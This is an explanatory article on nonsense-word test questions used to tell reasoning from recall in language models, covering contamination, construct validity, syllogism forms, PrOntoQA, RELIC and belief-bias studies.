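# Nonsense-word benchmark questions as a test of reasoning without recall in language models

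## What nonsense-word questions are and what they are meant to show

A nonsense-word item is a test question whose key words are invented or random, and whose answer follows from what the question itself states. Researchers give such items to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether a model can work out an answer that it has had no chance to remember. Here is a short question in ordinary English:

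> All sparrows are birds. All birds are animals. Does it follow that all sparrows are animals?

And here is the same question in invented words:

> All florps are dringles. All dringles are tazzles. Does it follow that all florps are tazzles?

The answer to both questions is yes, for the same reason. But a reader who skipped the first two sentences could still get the sparrow question right by knowing that sparrows are animals, while no prior knowledge would help with the florp question because the word is made up.

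People draw two inferences from questions like these. When a model answers the florp question correctly, they conclude that it reasoned. When a model does well with sparrows but badly with florps, they conclude that memory helped it with the sparrows. Both inferences are natural, but they depend on premises that are hard to establish.

### What a model can bring to a question

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. That list may well include "sparrow" but is unlikely to include "florp", so the tokeniser breaks "florp" into fragments that also occur in other words. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the network's internal numbers to predict the next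 token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web.

Benchmarks, the published sets of questions on which developers compare models, are also on the web. If test items or close copies of them get into the training data, the benchmark is contaminated. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, distinguish contamination by the test items themselves from task contamination, where the training data contain other examples from the same benchmark. In their example, a model that has seen three school maths problems may have to think about the fourth, but after 10,000 the next one can be routine. Invented words protect well against leaked test items but much less against task contamination, because a question with new names is still the same kind of question.

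Memory can help a model answer a question in at least three ways. Memorisation means answering by reproducing a question and answer, or a text, from training. Nwadike and colleagues define it as near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, which typically fails once the wording changes more than slightly. Stored knowledge is broader and includes facts and language skills that help with items that were not in the training data, such as the fact that sparrows are animals or the habit of forming plurals with "-s". Partial recall means recognising a familiar problem or text despite changed words and using what is remembered of it. For example, the famous riddle about a fox, a goose and a bag of beans is still recognisable when "fox" is replaced with "florp".

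### Ways of replacing the words

Experimenters have several kinds of replacement to choose from, and each leaves the model something different to work with.

| Replacement | Example | What remains or comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoword: an invented word that looks and sounds like a word of the language | "wumpus", as in the deduction benchmark PrOntoQA; "dwushed" | Familiar fragments and endings; "-ed" suggests a past tense |
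| Random string: meaningless letters or digits used as a name | "x7qk2" | Almost no hint of word class, but an unusual run of tokens |
| Deceptive renaming: a real but unrelated word | "attack" for "pick up" | A wrong meaning, which the model has to disregard |
| Altered spelling: a consistent change in how a real language is written | every "k" becomes "q" | The grammar and vocabulary of the language, in disguise |

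For a fair comparison the replacement should leave the steps to the answer alone. Let *q* be a question, *A*(*q*) its correct answer, and *s* a rule that renames words. The substitution is structure-preserving if the steps stay the same and

*A*(*s*(*q*)) = *s*(*A*(*q*)).

Renaming the words in a question and then answering it should give the same result as answering the original question and then renaming the words in the answer. For example, if the answer to "What are all birds?" is "animals", and "animals" is renamed "tazzles", the answer to the renamed question must be "tazzles". The answer to a yes-or-no question contains no renamed words, so it should stay the same.

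Replacing real words with invented ones can spoil a question in two ways. First, the question may not contain everything needed to answer it. Nwadike and colleagues quote an item from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, that asks where Sammy should go to find people. The right option is "populated areas", but if invented words replace "people" and "populated areas", the question can't be answered. Second, two words may be given the same new name. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, ran into this problem by accident while building a program to judge arguments in several languages. One English argument was that not every dog is a poodle and all dogs are canines, so some canines are not poodles. French uses "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so in translation the second premise became "all dogs are dogs" and the conclusion repeated the first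 premise. Their program looks for three distinct terms and could not find them, so it rejected a valid argument.

Words such as "all", "some" and "not" normally keep their places. Without them the florp question would have no structure to preserve.

### What a score is evidence for

Reasoning has no agreed definition. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a search that links the question to the answer through intermediate steps, where both the next step and when to stop depend on what the earlier steps produced. They use "comprehension" for answering from learned associations, as with Sammy and the populated areas. Others use "reasoning" more loosely, for any correct application of a rule. There is disagreement about whether pattern matching, which means choosing an answer from learned regularities of form, can also be reasoning.

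Psychologists had the same trouble with personality tests, and they call what such a test needs construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets. They worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark articles (78.2%) defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

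Bean and colleagues advise measuring only the target ability, and they say that commonsense reasoning is hard to separate from knowledge. One remedy they suggest is to test the knowledge separately and adjust the score. Nonsense words are a more drastic remedy because they try to remove the knowledge altogether. Bean and colleagues also warn that memorised partial answers or closely related material can undermine a result, so changing the names in a familiar problem does not guarantee a valid result.

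There are also statistical checks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two classical ones. Benchmarks for the same capability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with benchmarks for other capabilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a nonsense-word test followed scores on a trivia quiz more closely than scores on other reasoning tests, that would be a reason to doubt the test, however carefully its builders had chosen the words.

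### The success argument

The inference from right answers to reasoning has three premises:

1. The item was not in the training data, either word for word or as a close copy.
2. No stored knowledge about the item's words gives the answer.
3. Reasoning is then the only route left to a score above chance.

If all three hold, a model that scores above chance has reasoned. The argument works by elimination and depends mostly on success premise 3. Nwadike and colleagues similarly set memorisation and comprehension aside and call what is left "reasoning". However, they do not accept a right answer as proof that the model used neither of the other two. Their main recommendation is to check the intermediate steps a model writes down, because different processes can produce the same final answer.

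The florp question shows how many versions of a question success premise 3 allows. It is a syllogism with two premises, a conclusion and three terms. An experimenter with a list of 10,000 pseudowords can draw three different ones in order in 10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 = 999,700,020,000 ways, so this one syllogism has about 10<sup>12</sup> versions. No model has trained on more than a tiny fraction of them, so success premise 1 seems well supported.

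There are only 256 syllogistic forms, though. The major premise contains the predicate of the conclusion, and the minor premise contains its subject. Each of the three statements is one of four types: "All X are Y" (A), "No X are Y" (E), "Some X are Y" (I) or "Some X are not Y" (O). That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences, called moods. The middle term, the one missing from the conclusion ("dringles" above), can be the subject or the predicate in each premise, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 arrangements, called figures. Combining moods and figures gives 64 × 4 = 256 forms, of which traditional logic counts only 24 as valid. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) explains that modern logic accepts 15 of these unconditionally; the other nine also require that the things in question exist.

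| Figure | Middle term in the major premise | Middle term in the minor premise | Valid moods (major, minor, conclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | subject | predicate | AAA, EAE, AII, EIO, AAI, EAO |
| 2 | predicate | predicate | EAE, AEE, EIO, AOO, EAO, AEO |
| 3 | subject | subject | AAI, IAI, AII, EAO, OAO, EIO |
| 4 | predicate | subject | AAI, AEE, IAI, EAO, EIO, AEO |

In the florps question, "tazzles" is the predicate of the conclusion, so "All dringles are tazzles" is the major premise. The middle term, "dringles", is the subject of that premise and the predicate of "All florps are dringles", which makes this figure 1. All three statements are of type A, and AAA is in the first row of the table, so the answer is yes. The same table answers all the trillion versions of this question and every version of the other 255 forms.

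Muhamad and colleagues built a system in which the model Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each argument with the letters A, B and C for its terms, and an ordinary program then looks up the form. On the English part of a 2026 competition, the system judged 100% of the arguments correctly, compared with 98.43% when the model answered directly.

Looking up a form does not count as reasoning under the search definition, because the number of steps is fixed in advance. It is still a legitimate way to do logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) describes checking a new syllogism as comparing it with cases already defined, and medieval students memorized the valid moods from a Latin verse. Recognizing which form an argument has also takes some abstraction. But a high score cannot show that the model derived the conclusion from the premises,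 because the list of valid forms is in any logic textbook and so, very probably, in the training data.

An experimenter can hold out some of the forms from training, as well as the words. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) divides the 256 forms into 128 for training, 64 for development and 64 for testing, and keeps all renderings of a form in the same set. This is a stronger test than using new words alone, but it controls only for the study's own training, not for what the model learned in pretraining.

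It makes more sense to compare a model's score with the best simple rule than with random guessing, because such a rule may do far better. If every syllogism form came up equally often, 232 of the 256 would be invalid, and a program that always answered "invalid" would be right 90.6% of the time.

### The drop argument

The other inference compares two scores. The substitution gap is a model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the same items with the words replaced. The argument from a gap to memory again has three premises:

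1. The reasoning steps are unchanged.
2. Nothing else about the item became harder.
3. The score fell.

If these hold, something other than the reasoning steps was supporting the original score, and memory is the obvious candidate.

Drop premise 1 is true by definition if the substitution preserves the question's structure. Drop premise 3 reports an observation, but a small test set can show a fall in scores by chance, and Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Most of the problems are with drop premise 2. An invented name usually takes more tokens than a familiar word, and three invented names are easier to mix up than "sparrows", "birds" and "animals". The choice of invented words may also matter. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) used three separate sets of 200 because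 different invented words split into different tokens and might give different results. With only one set, researchers cannot tell whether an effect is general or specific to those words.

The conclusion is also vague, because "memory" could mean two things. It could mean a leaked test item, which would seriously undermine the benchmark, or general knowledge, such as that sparrows are animals, which is hardly a problem. The gap alone does not separate the two. A gap of zero also doesn't prove that memory played no part, since a model may still match a renamed problem to one in its training data.

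### Where the method comes from

Both arguments are older than language models. The success argument appears in Jean Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), which tested whether young children have rules for word endings or have only stored the words they hear. A child could have memorised "witches", so Berko used invented words such as "gutch", whose plurals a child could not have memorised. An experimenter showed each child a picture of a bird-like creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and waited for the child to supply the plural. Among preschool children aged four and five, 76% said "wugs", as did 97% of first-graders. The wug test has been a standard tool of linguistics ever since.

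Berko's results also contain an early example of a substitution gap. "Glass" and the invented "tass" end in the same sound and need the same extra syllable in the plural. Preschoolers scored 75% on "glasses" and 28% on "tasses", a gap of 47 points. First-graders scored 99% and 39%, a gap of 60 points. Novelty alone is a poor explanation, because "wug" was just as new and the children had little trouble with it. Drop premise 2 is therefore fairly well supported here, and many of the children seem to have known "glasses" as a word before they knew the rule behind it.

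Inferring a rule from the answer "wugs" is less safe when a language model takes the test. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J, an older model whose training text is public, 200 invented adjectives and tested whether it preferred to turn them into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". They first checked that neither the adjectives nor the resulting nouns occurred in the training text, so success premise 1 held about as firmly as it can. They then compared GPT-J's choices with the predictions of two simpler programs, one that learns rules and one that relies on similarity to stored examples.

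For endings with a regular pattern, such as "-able" and "-ish", the two programs made identical predictions, so GPT-J's nearly faultless record could not show which program better described its behaviour. Their predictions differed for irregular endings. For "-ous" adjectives, the similarity program matched GPT-J's choices 70.3% of the time and the best version of the rule program 65.7%. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-J turned "pepulative", for example, into "pepulativeness", where the rule program predicted "-ity". A close neighbour of the word is "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. A word can be entirely new and still resemble words the model has met often, which is a problem for success premise 2. *Derivational Morphology* studies word formation in one model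 and does not test deduction directly, but its warning applies more generally: behaviour that fits a rule is not evidence that a rule produced it. A later wug test in several languages, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), reached the result in its title using 30 invented nouns per language. This is probably because larger communities of speakers produce more text to train on, so stored language skill affects the score even when the words are invented.

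In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to machine reading. They turned about 300,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail into roughly a million questions by blanking out one name in a summary sentence. But a program might fill the blank without reading the article. Asked "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", it could answer "cancer" simply because the Daily Mail writes about cancer so much. So they replaced every person, place and organisation with a marker such as "ent212", and shuffled the markers each time an item came up, so that no marker could acquire a meaning. They wrote that using the article was then "the only remaining strategy", and that the scores therefore "truly" measured reading comprehension, which is the success argument applied to comprehension instead of reasoning.

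A system could use the article to answer many of the questions without understanding it. The articles contain about 26 named entities each, so a blind guess is right around 4% of the time, but Hermann and colleagues found that the most frequent entity in the article was the right answer to 30.5% of the CNN questions and 25.6% of the Daily Mail ones. A year later, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, built a classifier on a short list of features, such as how often an entity occurs, how early it first appears and whether the words beside it match the words beside the blank. It got 67.9% of the CNN questions right, compared with 63.8% for the best neural network in the original study. Their own neural network reached 73.6%.

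Chen and colleagues also read 100 of the CNN questions by hand. Only two required combining several sentences. In 54, the answer was in a single sentence that matched or paraphrased the question, and in another 19 a partial clue was enough. Success premise 3 therefore failed, because many questions could still be answered by matching words, even with world knowledge shut out. The remaining 25 contained errors from the automatic processing or were so ambiguous that Chen and colleagues did not think people could answer them with confidence. They noted that the markers occasionally made a question very difficult or impossible for a human reader, so drop premise 2 failed in those cases. A lower score after such a change may reflect a problem with the question more than a weakness in the model.

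Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, brought the method close to its present form. They used sentences that combine invented nouns and verbs with ordinary grammatical words, which they call jabberwocky-type sentences after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. English speakers can tell that "All Jabberwocks flug, but some Jabberwocks don't flug" is a contradiction without knowing what "flug" means. Goodwin and colleagues trained four neural networks on pairs of sentences in a small artificial language to name the logical relation between them. The networks got about 93 to 96% right on new combinations of familiar words. The researchers also tested them on pairs with untrained nouns and verbs, including contradictions like "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug", where the answer is the same whatever the words mean. The best network scored 90.7% on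 these contradictions and the worst 23.7%, and results varied widely from one set of invented words to the next. With about nine times as much training data, the scores ranged from 73.7 to 85.5%.

These small networks had learned only the artificial language, so their scores predict little about current models. The fall is still instructive because memorised test items cannot explain it. The pairs with familiar words were also new to the networks. The networks had learned the meanings of "all", "some" and "not" partly in connection with particular nouns and verbs, and those meanings failed to carry over to unfamiliar words.

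## Deduction and grammar puzzles generated from invented words

The florp question takes a single step. PrOntoQA, a much-cited benchmark, chains up to five such steps and also checks the reasoning that a model writes on the way to its answer. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built it to address two problems they saw in earlier reasoning tests. A model might retrieve the answer to a question about the real world, or it might guess the answer from some regularity in the questions. Invented words deal with the first problem, and checking the steps is meant to deal with the second.

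### How a program writes an item

PrOntoQA stands for "Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering". An ontology here is a hierarchy of concepts in which every member of one concept is also a member of the next. A program generates a random hierarchy of three to ten concepts and may give each concept a property. The hierarchy has no branches, to keep the items simple.

The program then picks a starting concept, places a named individual under it and climbs the line for the required number of steps. Each step is an application of modus ponens, which in logical notation is

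∀*x* (*f*(*x*) → *g*(*x*)), *f*(*a*) ⊢ *g*(*a*).

If every *f* is a *g*, and *a* is an *f*, then *a* is a *g*. Finally, a simple grammar turns the hierarchy into English sentences and the proof into a question with a worked solution. A coin flip decides whether the question is about the conclusion or its opposite, so "true" and "false" come up equally often.

One item in the paper has this hierarchy, where each arrow means "every … is a …":

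jompus → rompus → zumpus → tumpus → wumpus → impus → dumpus → vumpus → numpus

Most of these creatures have a property. For example, zumpuses are feisty, tumpuses are small, and dumpuses are not hot. The item also includes the rule that every yumpus is hot, although yumpuses are outside the line. Given that Alex is a zumpus, the model must decide whether the statement "Alex is hot" is true or false.

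The solution takes five steps. Alex is a tumpus, therefore a wumpus, therefore an impus, therefore a dumpus, and therefore not hot, so the answer is "false". The sentences in the item appear in the reverse order, starting with vumpuses and ending with jompuses, which Saparov and He call top-down. In their bottom-up items, the sentences follow the order of the proof.

### How the checker grades each step

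A model gets eight solved items and then a ninth to solve. The solved items show it how to write out a proof in short, regular sentences, which a program can translate back into logic. The program then grades each step on three points: whether it follows from what came before, whether it applies the rule exactly once, and whether it belongs to the proof. These are some steps a model might write about Alex:

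| Step | Grade |
|---|---|
| Alex is a zumpus, so Alex is a tumpus | Correct |
| Alex is a zumpus, so Alex is a wumpus | Valid, but skips a step |
| All zumpuses are wumpuses, so Alex is a wumpus | Valid, but needs a rule other than modus ponens |
| Alex is a dumpus, so Alex is a vumpus | Valid but misleading, because it leads away from the answer |
| Alex is a numpus, so Alex is a jompus | Invalid |

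A whole proof is correct if an unbroken chain of acceptable steps leads from the given statements to the right conclusion. Saparov and He tried stricter and more lenient definitions of "acceptable". Across their 48 experiments, the share of right answers agreed poorly with the strictest measure and best with the most lenient one, which allows skipped steps and the extra rule. They concluded that the share of right answers is a fair measure of reasoning on this benchmark. They tested models from 2022, so this may not hold for later ones.

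### Where InstructGPT went wrong

The best model in the study was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. On the Alex item, it wrote four correct steps, reaching "Alex is a dumpus". The item contains two statements about dumpuses, that they are vumpuses and that they are not hot. The second would have finished the proof, but InstructGPT used the first and wrote that Alex is a vumpus.

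That is true but doesn't help. InstructGPT then continued to numpus, where there was no further statement to use. It made up the statement that numpuses are jompuses, which put Alex at the bottom of the hierarchy. Two more steps brought Alex back to being a zumpus. This time InstructGPT used the statement that zumpuses are feisty, concluded that Alex is feisty, and answered "True".

At every earlier concept, InstructGPT also had to choose between a property and the next concept up, and the next concept was always right. The model may have taken the wrong step because that step continued the pattern.

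In the five-step items with invented words, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct path was most often a valid but misleading step, and the longer InstructGPT stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return. Smaller models more often first went wrong with an invalid or skipped step. Saparov and He describe the weakness as one of planning, because the model could take a valid step but was bad at choosing which one to take.

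They tried two remedies on the hardest setting, five steps in top-down order, where InstructGPT gave a correct proof 54.5% of the time. Sampling 40 solutions to each item and keeping the one the model gave the most probability raised this to 56%, and including wrong turns and recoveries in the solved examples raised it to 55%. Neither result was significantly different from the original. In the failures they inspected, the model gave wrong proofs a higher probability than right ones, so sampling more proofs would not have helped.

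### Invented, true and false hierarchies

Saparov and He also made two versions with real words. The "true" version uses real hierarchies, such as cats, carnivores and mammals. The "false" version puts real words into a random hierarchy, which produces statements like "All mammals are cats". They tested six models from the GPT-3 family on items of one, three and five steps, with 400 items for each combination of settings.

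Only InstructGPT did better than chance. With invented words, it did well on one-step and three-step items but fell to chance on five-step items in top-down order. It did much better on the true version, where its accuracy was no lower at five steps than at three. On the false version, it did about as well as with invented words, or slightly worse.

This is a drop argument, and Saparov and He draw the usual conclusion that the model relied heavily on its knowledge of the world. The false version strengthens their case. If InstructGPT had struggled with "wumpus" because the word is unfamiliar and splits into odd tokens, it should have done better with "cat" and "mammal" in the same random arrangements, but it did not. This supports drop premise 2, although false statements may be hard for a separate reason, which could cancel out any benefit from familiar words.

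A different problem has to do with the prompts. The true version has only three hierarchies, written by hand, and the eight solved examples come from the same three. If the program picks each hierarchy with equal probability, the chance that at least one example shares its hierarchy with the test item is

1 − (2/3)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 96%.

The examples in InstructGPT's prompt therefore usually included the relevant hierarchy, sometimes with part of the proof already worked out. Some of the model's advantage on the true version may have come from these examples rather than from pretraining. The invented hierarchies are random, so the examples don't help in this way.

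### What a model can answer by matching words

PrOntoQA does not meet success premise 3, which requires that reasoning be the only way to the answer, because there are at least three other ways. The success argument is still especially tempting here, since a model has no facts about invented things such as zumpuses to recall. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, chose the version with invented words because, they wrote, a large model "can not bypass the reasoning" by using common sense or memory.

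The simplest shortcut is to look for the word in the question. Without the sentence about yumpuses, the Alex item would mention heat only once, to say that dumpuses are not hot, and a model could answer "false" without finding out what Alex is. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT got almost every item right without such an extra sentence. They therefore added a distractor to each item, a sentence that gives the opposite property to an unrelated concept. The yumpus sentence is the distractor in the Alex item, which therefore contains both "hot" and "not hot".

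However, the distractor introduces another clue. Its concept has no connection to the hierarchy, so the concept's name appears in no other sentence. In the Alex item, "yumpus" occurs in one sentence and "dumpus" in three. A program could find the two sentences about heat, ignore the one whose creature appears nowhere else, and answer from the other. This rule also gives the right answer to the other nonsense-word item that Saparov and He print with a distractor, about an impus named Polly. InstructGPT evidently did not use the rule, since it fell to chance on the longer items, but a model with enough practice on such items could learn it.

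Checking the proof catches both of these shortcuts, since neither produces any steps, but it does not catch the third, which is to follow words from sentence to sentence. A program could start with "zumpus", find a sentence that begins with that word, move to the word at the other end, and repeat, checking each time whether any sentence about the current creature mentions heat. If it wrote down each move, it would produce a perfect proof.

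It would need to track word order, because "Rompuses are zumpuses" also contains "zumpus" but leads the wrong way. It would not need to know what "every" means and would hardly need to understand "not". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that PrOntoQA's negated properties work as separate names, so "not hot" might as well be one word, and that modus ponens is the only rule a proof requires.

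Following the words from one statement to the next counts as reasoning under the definition that Nwadike and colleagues use, because each jump and the decision to stop depend on the previous jump. In this respect PrOntoQA requires more than a syllogism, which a model can look up in a list of 256 forms. Following the words is also logically sound for statements of this type, but it covers very little beyond them. A high score is good evidence that a model can chain "every" statements together, but not that it can handle "some", "or" or a rule with exceptions.

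A proof checker can also grade only what a model writes down. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) gave GPT-4 PrOntoQA items without asking for an explanation. It usually replied with just "True" or "False", and it was right 83% of the time. It may have worked through the steps internally or used a shortcut, and a proof checker cannot show which.

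### Scores since 2022

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the version with invented words. When it reasoned step by step, it got 76% of one-step items right, 72% of three-step items and 66% of five-step items. They then built a system that checks where each possible step would lead before choosing one. With the same model, the full system scored 91%, 81% and 73%. This fits the diagnosis that planning was the weak point, although the confidence intervals overlap at five steps.

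McGinness and Baumgartner followed the leading models over 18 months. They used 300 items of one to three steps from the false version, with distractors. The table shows results for five of the nine leading models they tested, first with the question alone and then with instructions to reason from the facts towards the answer.

| Model | Period | Bare question | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
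| GPT-3 | December 2023 | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| o3 | June 2025 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 98.7% | 100% |

The last two are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. When these models answered correctly, their written reasoning almost always contained every required step. The 100% figure for o3 is based on only 123 completed items.

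These items are short and use real words, so the scores are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's on five-step items about wumpuses. But the benchmark as a whole no longer distinguishes strong models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* lists its saturation as high, meaning that the best scores are close to the maximum. InstructGPT's failures are now mainly of historical interest, but some researchers still use the benchmark to test new methods. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), for example, uses it as one of four test sets.

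Models have also solved many other benchmarks. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as solved once a model reaches 80%, and logical and commonsense reasoning are among the categories that make up most of the solved benchmarks. It also raises the possibility that models do well on older benchmarks partly because they have seen the material before.

### Have the wumpuses become familiar?

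There are good reasons to suspect this of PrOntoQA. The Alex and Polly items use the same ten invented names in a different order. Saparov and He published their generator and all the models' answers online under a permissive licence, and they suggested that others use PrOntoQA to train models. McGinness and Baumgartner found that by 2025 leading models could describe the benchmark when asked about it.

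They checked whether this mattered by replacing all the concept names, properties and personal names in the generator with new ones, such as "angel" for "animal". Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse. Its score on the bare question rose from 89.7% to 99.3%, and its scores with three other prompts were between 98.7% and 100% both before and after. (Their main results give 98.7% instead of 89.7% for what seems to be the same test, but the new names did no harm on either figure.) Falcon 3, a much smaller model, fell from 99.7% to 93.0%. It only had to translate the items into a formal language for a logic program to solve, so the drop was in translation, not deduction.

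The test provides no evidence that Gemini relied on remembered names. It cannot show whether Gemini had been trained on items of this type, because the sentence forms and the structure of the proofs stayed the same.

Practice carries over from one invented vocabulary to another. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), including PrOntoQA co-creator Saparov, trained models on computer-generated proofs about invented attributes such as "zorbi". Each problem gives facts, rules and a conclusion to prove, and the model has to name the next step immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps ahead one must search to tell the right branch from the wrong one.

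This is close to the ability that InstructGPT lacked, and training can improve it greatly. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, reached 98% accuracy on problems with a lookahead of up to 256 when the difficulty rose gradually during training, but got stuck at about 45% when it trained on the full range of difficulties from the start.

Huang and colleagues then tested a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, on other benchmarks. On a version of PrOntoQA extended to longer proofs, it scored 57.1% after gradual training and 52.0% after the same amount of training without the gradual increase. Both versions of the model had practised on nonsense-word proofs, so the five-point difference measures only the benefit of the gradual schedule. The gain was larger on ProofWriter, another deduction benchmark, where the scores were 54.9% and 40.6%. Gradual training scored higher on 11 of the 14 benchmarks, and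 the difference was statistically significant on eight of those.

For a test like PrOntoQA, practice on proofs about zorbis works much like task contamination, and using new names does not prevent it. A high score can therefore reflect specialised training as well as general ability. Correct answers still have value, since people also learn logic by practising, and the gains on differently worded benchmarks suggest that the models learned more than a sentence pattern. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot easily find out how much such practice a model has had.

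### New rules as well as new names

Every PrOntoQA item has the same basic structure, whatever its creatures are called. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varies the structure too. Each problem provides a context-free grammar, which is a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and the model must decide whether the rules can produce a particular string. A program generates the rules at random, so each grammar is new.

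In a small example grammar from the paper, the starting symbol S turns into A and B, A turns into C and D, and B turns into E and F. C, D, E and F then turn into the "words" t43, t51, t66 and t72, respectively. This grammar can produce only the string "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the answer is no if the first two words are swapped.

The real problems are much larger. The test set has 200 grammars with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 words. Several rules may apply to the same symbol, so a model has to try different combinations and may have to go back when one fails.

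The number of possible grammars is enormous. With *n* intermediate symbols and *t* words, Petty and colleagues prove that there are at least

2<sup>*n*³ + *nt* − 2*n*</sup>

different ones. For just five symbols and five words this is 2<sup>140</sup>, or about 10<sup>42</sup>. No list of forms, like the one for syllogisms, could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

Petty and colleagues tested eight models. Guessing would give 50%.

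| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 47.9% |

They ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so the scores say little about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy dropped sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 words, depending on the model, and was close to chance for the largest grammars. The small grammars were just as new to the models as the large ones, so a lack of memorized answers cannot explain the decline. But larger grammars and longer strings require more work. With the standard methods, the work grows with the number of rules and with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times as much work.

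A model that kept applying a correct method would therefore write more as the strings got longer. The amount the OpenAI models wrote peaked early, at around a tenth of the limit, and then fell. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models into attempts to apply the rules and guesses based on superficial features. GPT-5's labels matched those of human judges on 83% of a sample of 62 answers. Attempts to apply the rules became rarer at about the string lengths where the models began to write less.

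OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but the length of that reasoning rose and fell in the same way. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models also switched to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". This inference is reasonable but indirect.

Some of the guesses were right. The distilled DeepSeek model rejected one string because it did not contain "t27", a word that was not in the grammar either. The grammar could not produce the string, so the answer counted as correct. Even with new names and rules, a single right answer may not have come from reasoning. An average well above 50% is better evidence, but it may also reflect shortcuts, because the impossible strings in the test were random sequences of words, which can look different from strings that follow rules. For testing stronger models, the researchers recommend near misses, which their software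 can make by slightly altering a valid string.

Training the two Gemma models on problems from the test, with the correct answers supplied, did not significantly improve their accuracy. This suggests that the models had not simply misinterpreted the question and that they learned no easy shortcut from the training problems. The result is weaker evidence about larger models, or about training that shows the steps as well as the answers.

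A model solving RELIC problems may still rely on recall, because it has probably read about the standard computer science methods for deciding whether a grammar produces a string. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that success would show that a model can apply a known method to a new problem, not that it can invent one. Similarly, most people would say that a pupil who uses long division on two numbers she has never seen together is reasoning, even though she remembers the method.

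## Nonsense terms in tests of belief bias

PrOntoQA's false hierarchies put a model's knowledge in conflict with the logic of the question. Psychologists had long tested people in the same way, and found that they tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion and reject it if they don't, whether or not the conclusion follows. This tendency, called belief bias, is one kind of content effect, which is any influence of a problem's subject matter on a judgement that should depend only on its form.

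### Arguments about cigarettes

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students four short passages, each containing two premises. They asked the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to judge whether a given conclusion followed. The first two rows of this table show a pair of the arguments, slightly reworded. The third row, which was not part of the experiment, has the same form in invented words.

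| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
| Unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Nonsense | No florps are dringles. Some tazzles are dringles. | Some tazzles are not florps. |

All three arguments are valid. The tazzles that are dringles cannot be florps, so some tazzles are not florps. Turning the conclusion round makes the argument invalid, because "Some florps are not tazzles" does not follow. (No dogs are cats and some animals are cats, but every dog is an animal.) Evans and colleagues made their invalid arguments in this way. The students accepted the conclusions at these rates:

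| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Validity made no difference to how the students judged believable conclusions, but it mattered a good deal for unbelievable ones, so the students were not ignoring the logic altogether. They were right 92% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted.

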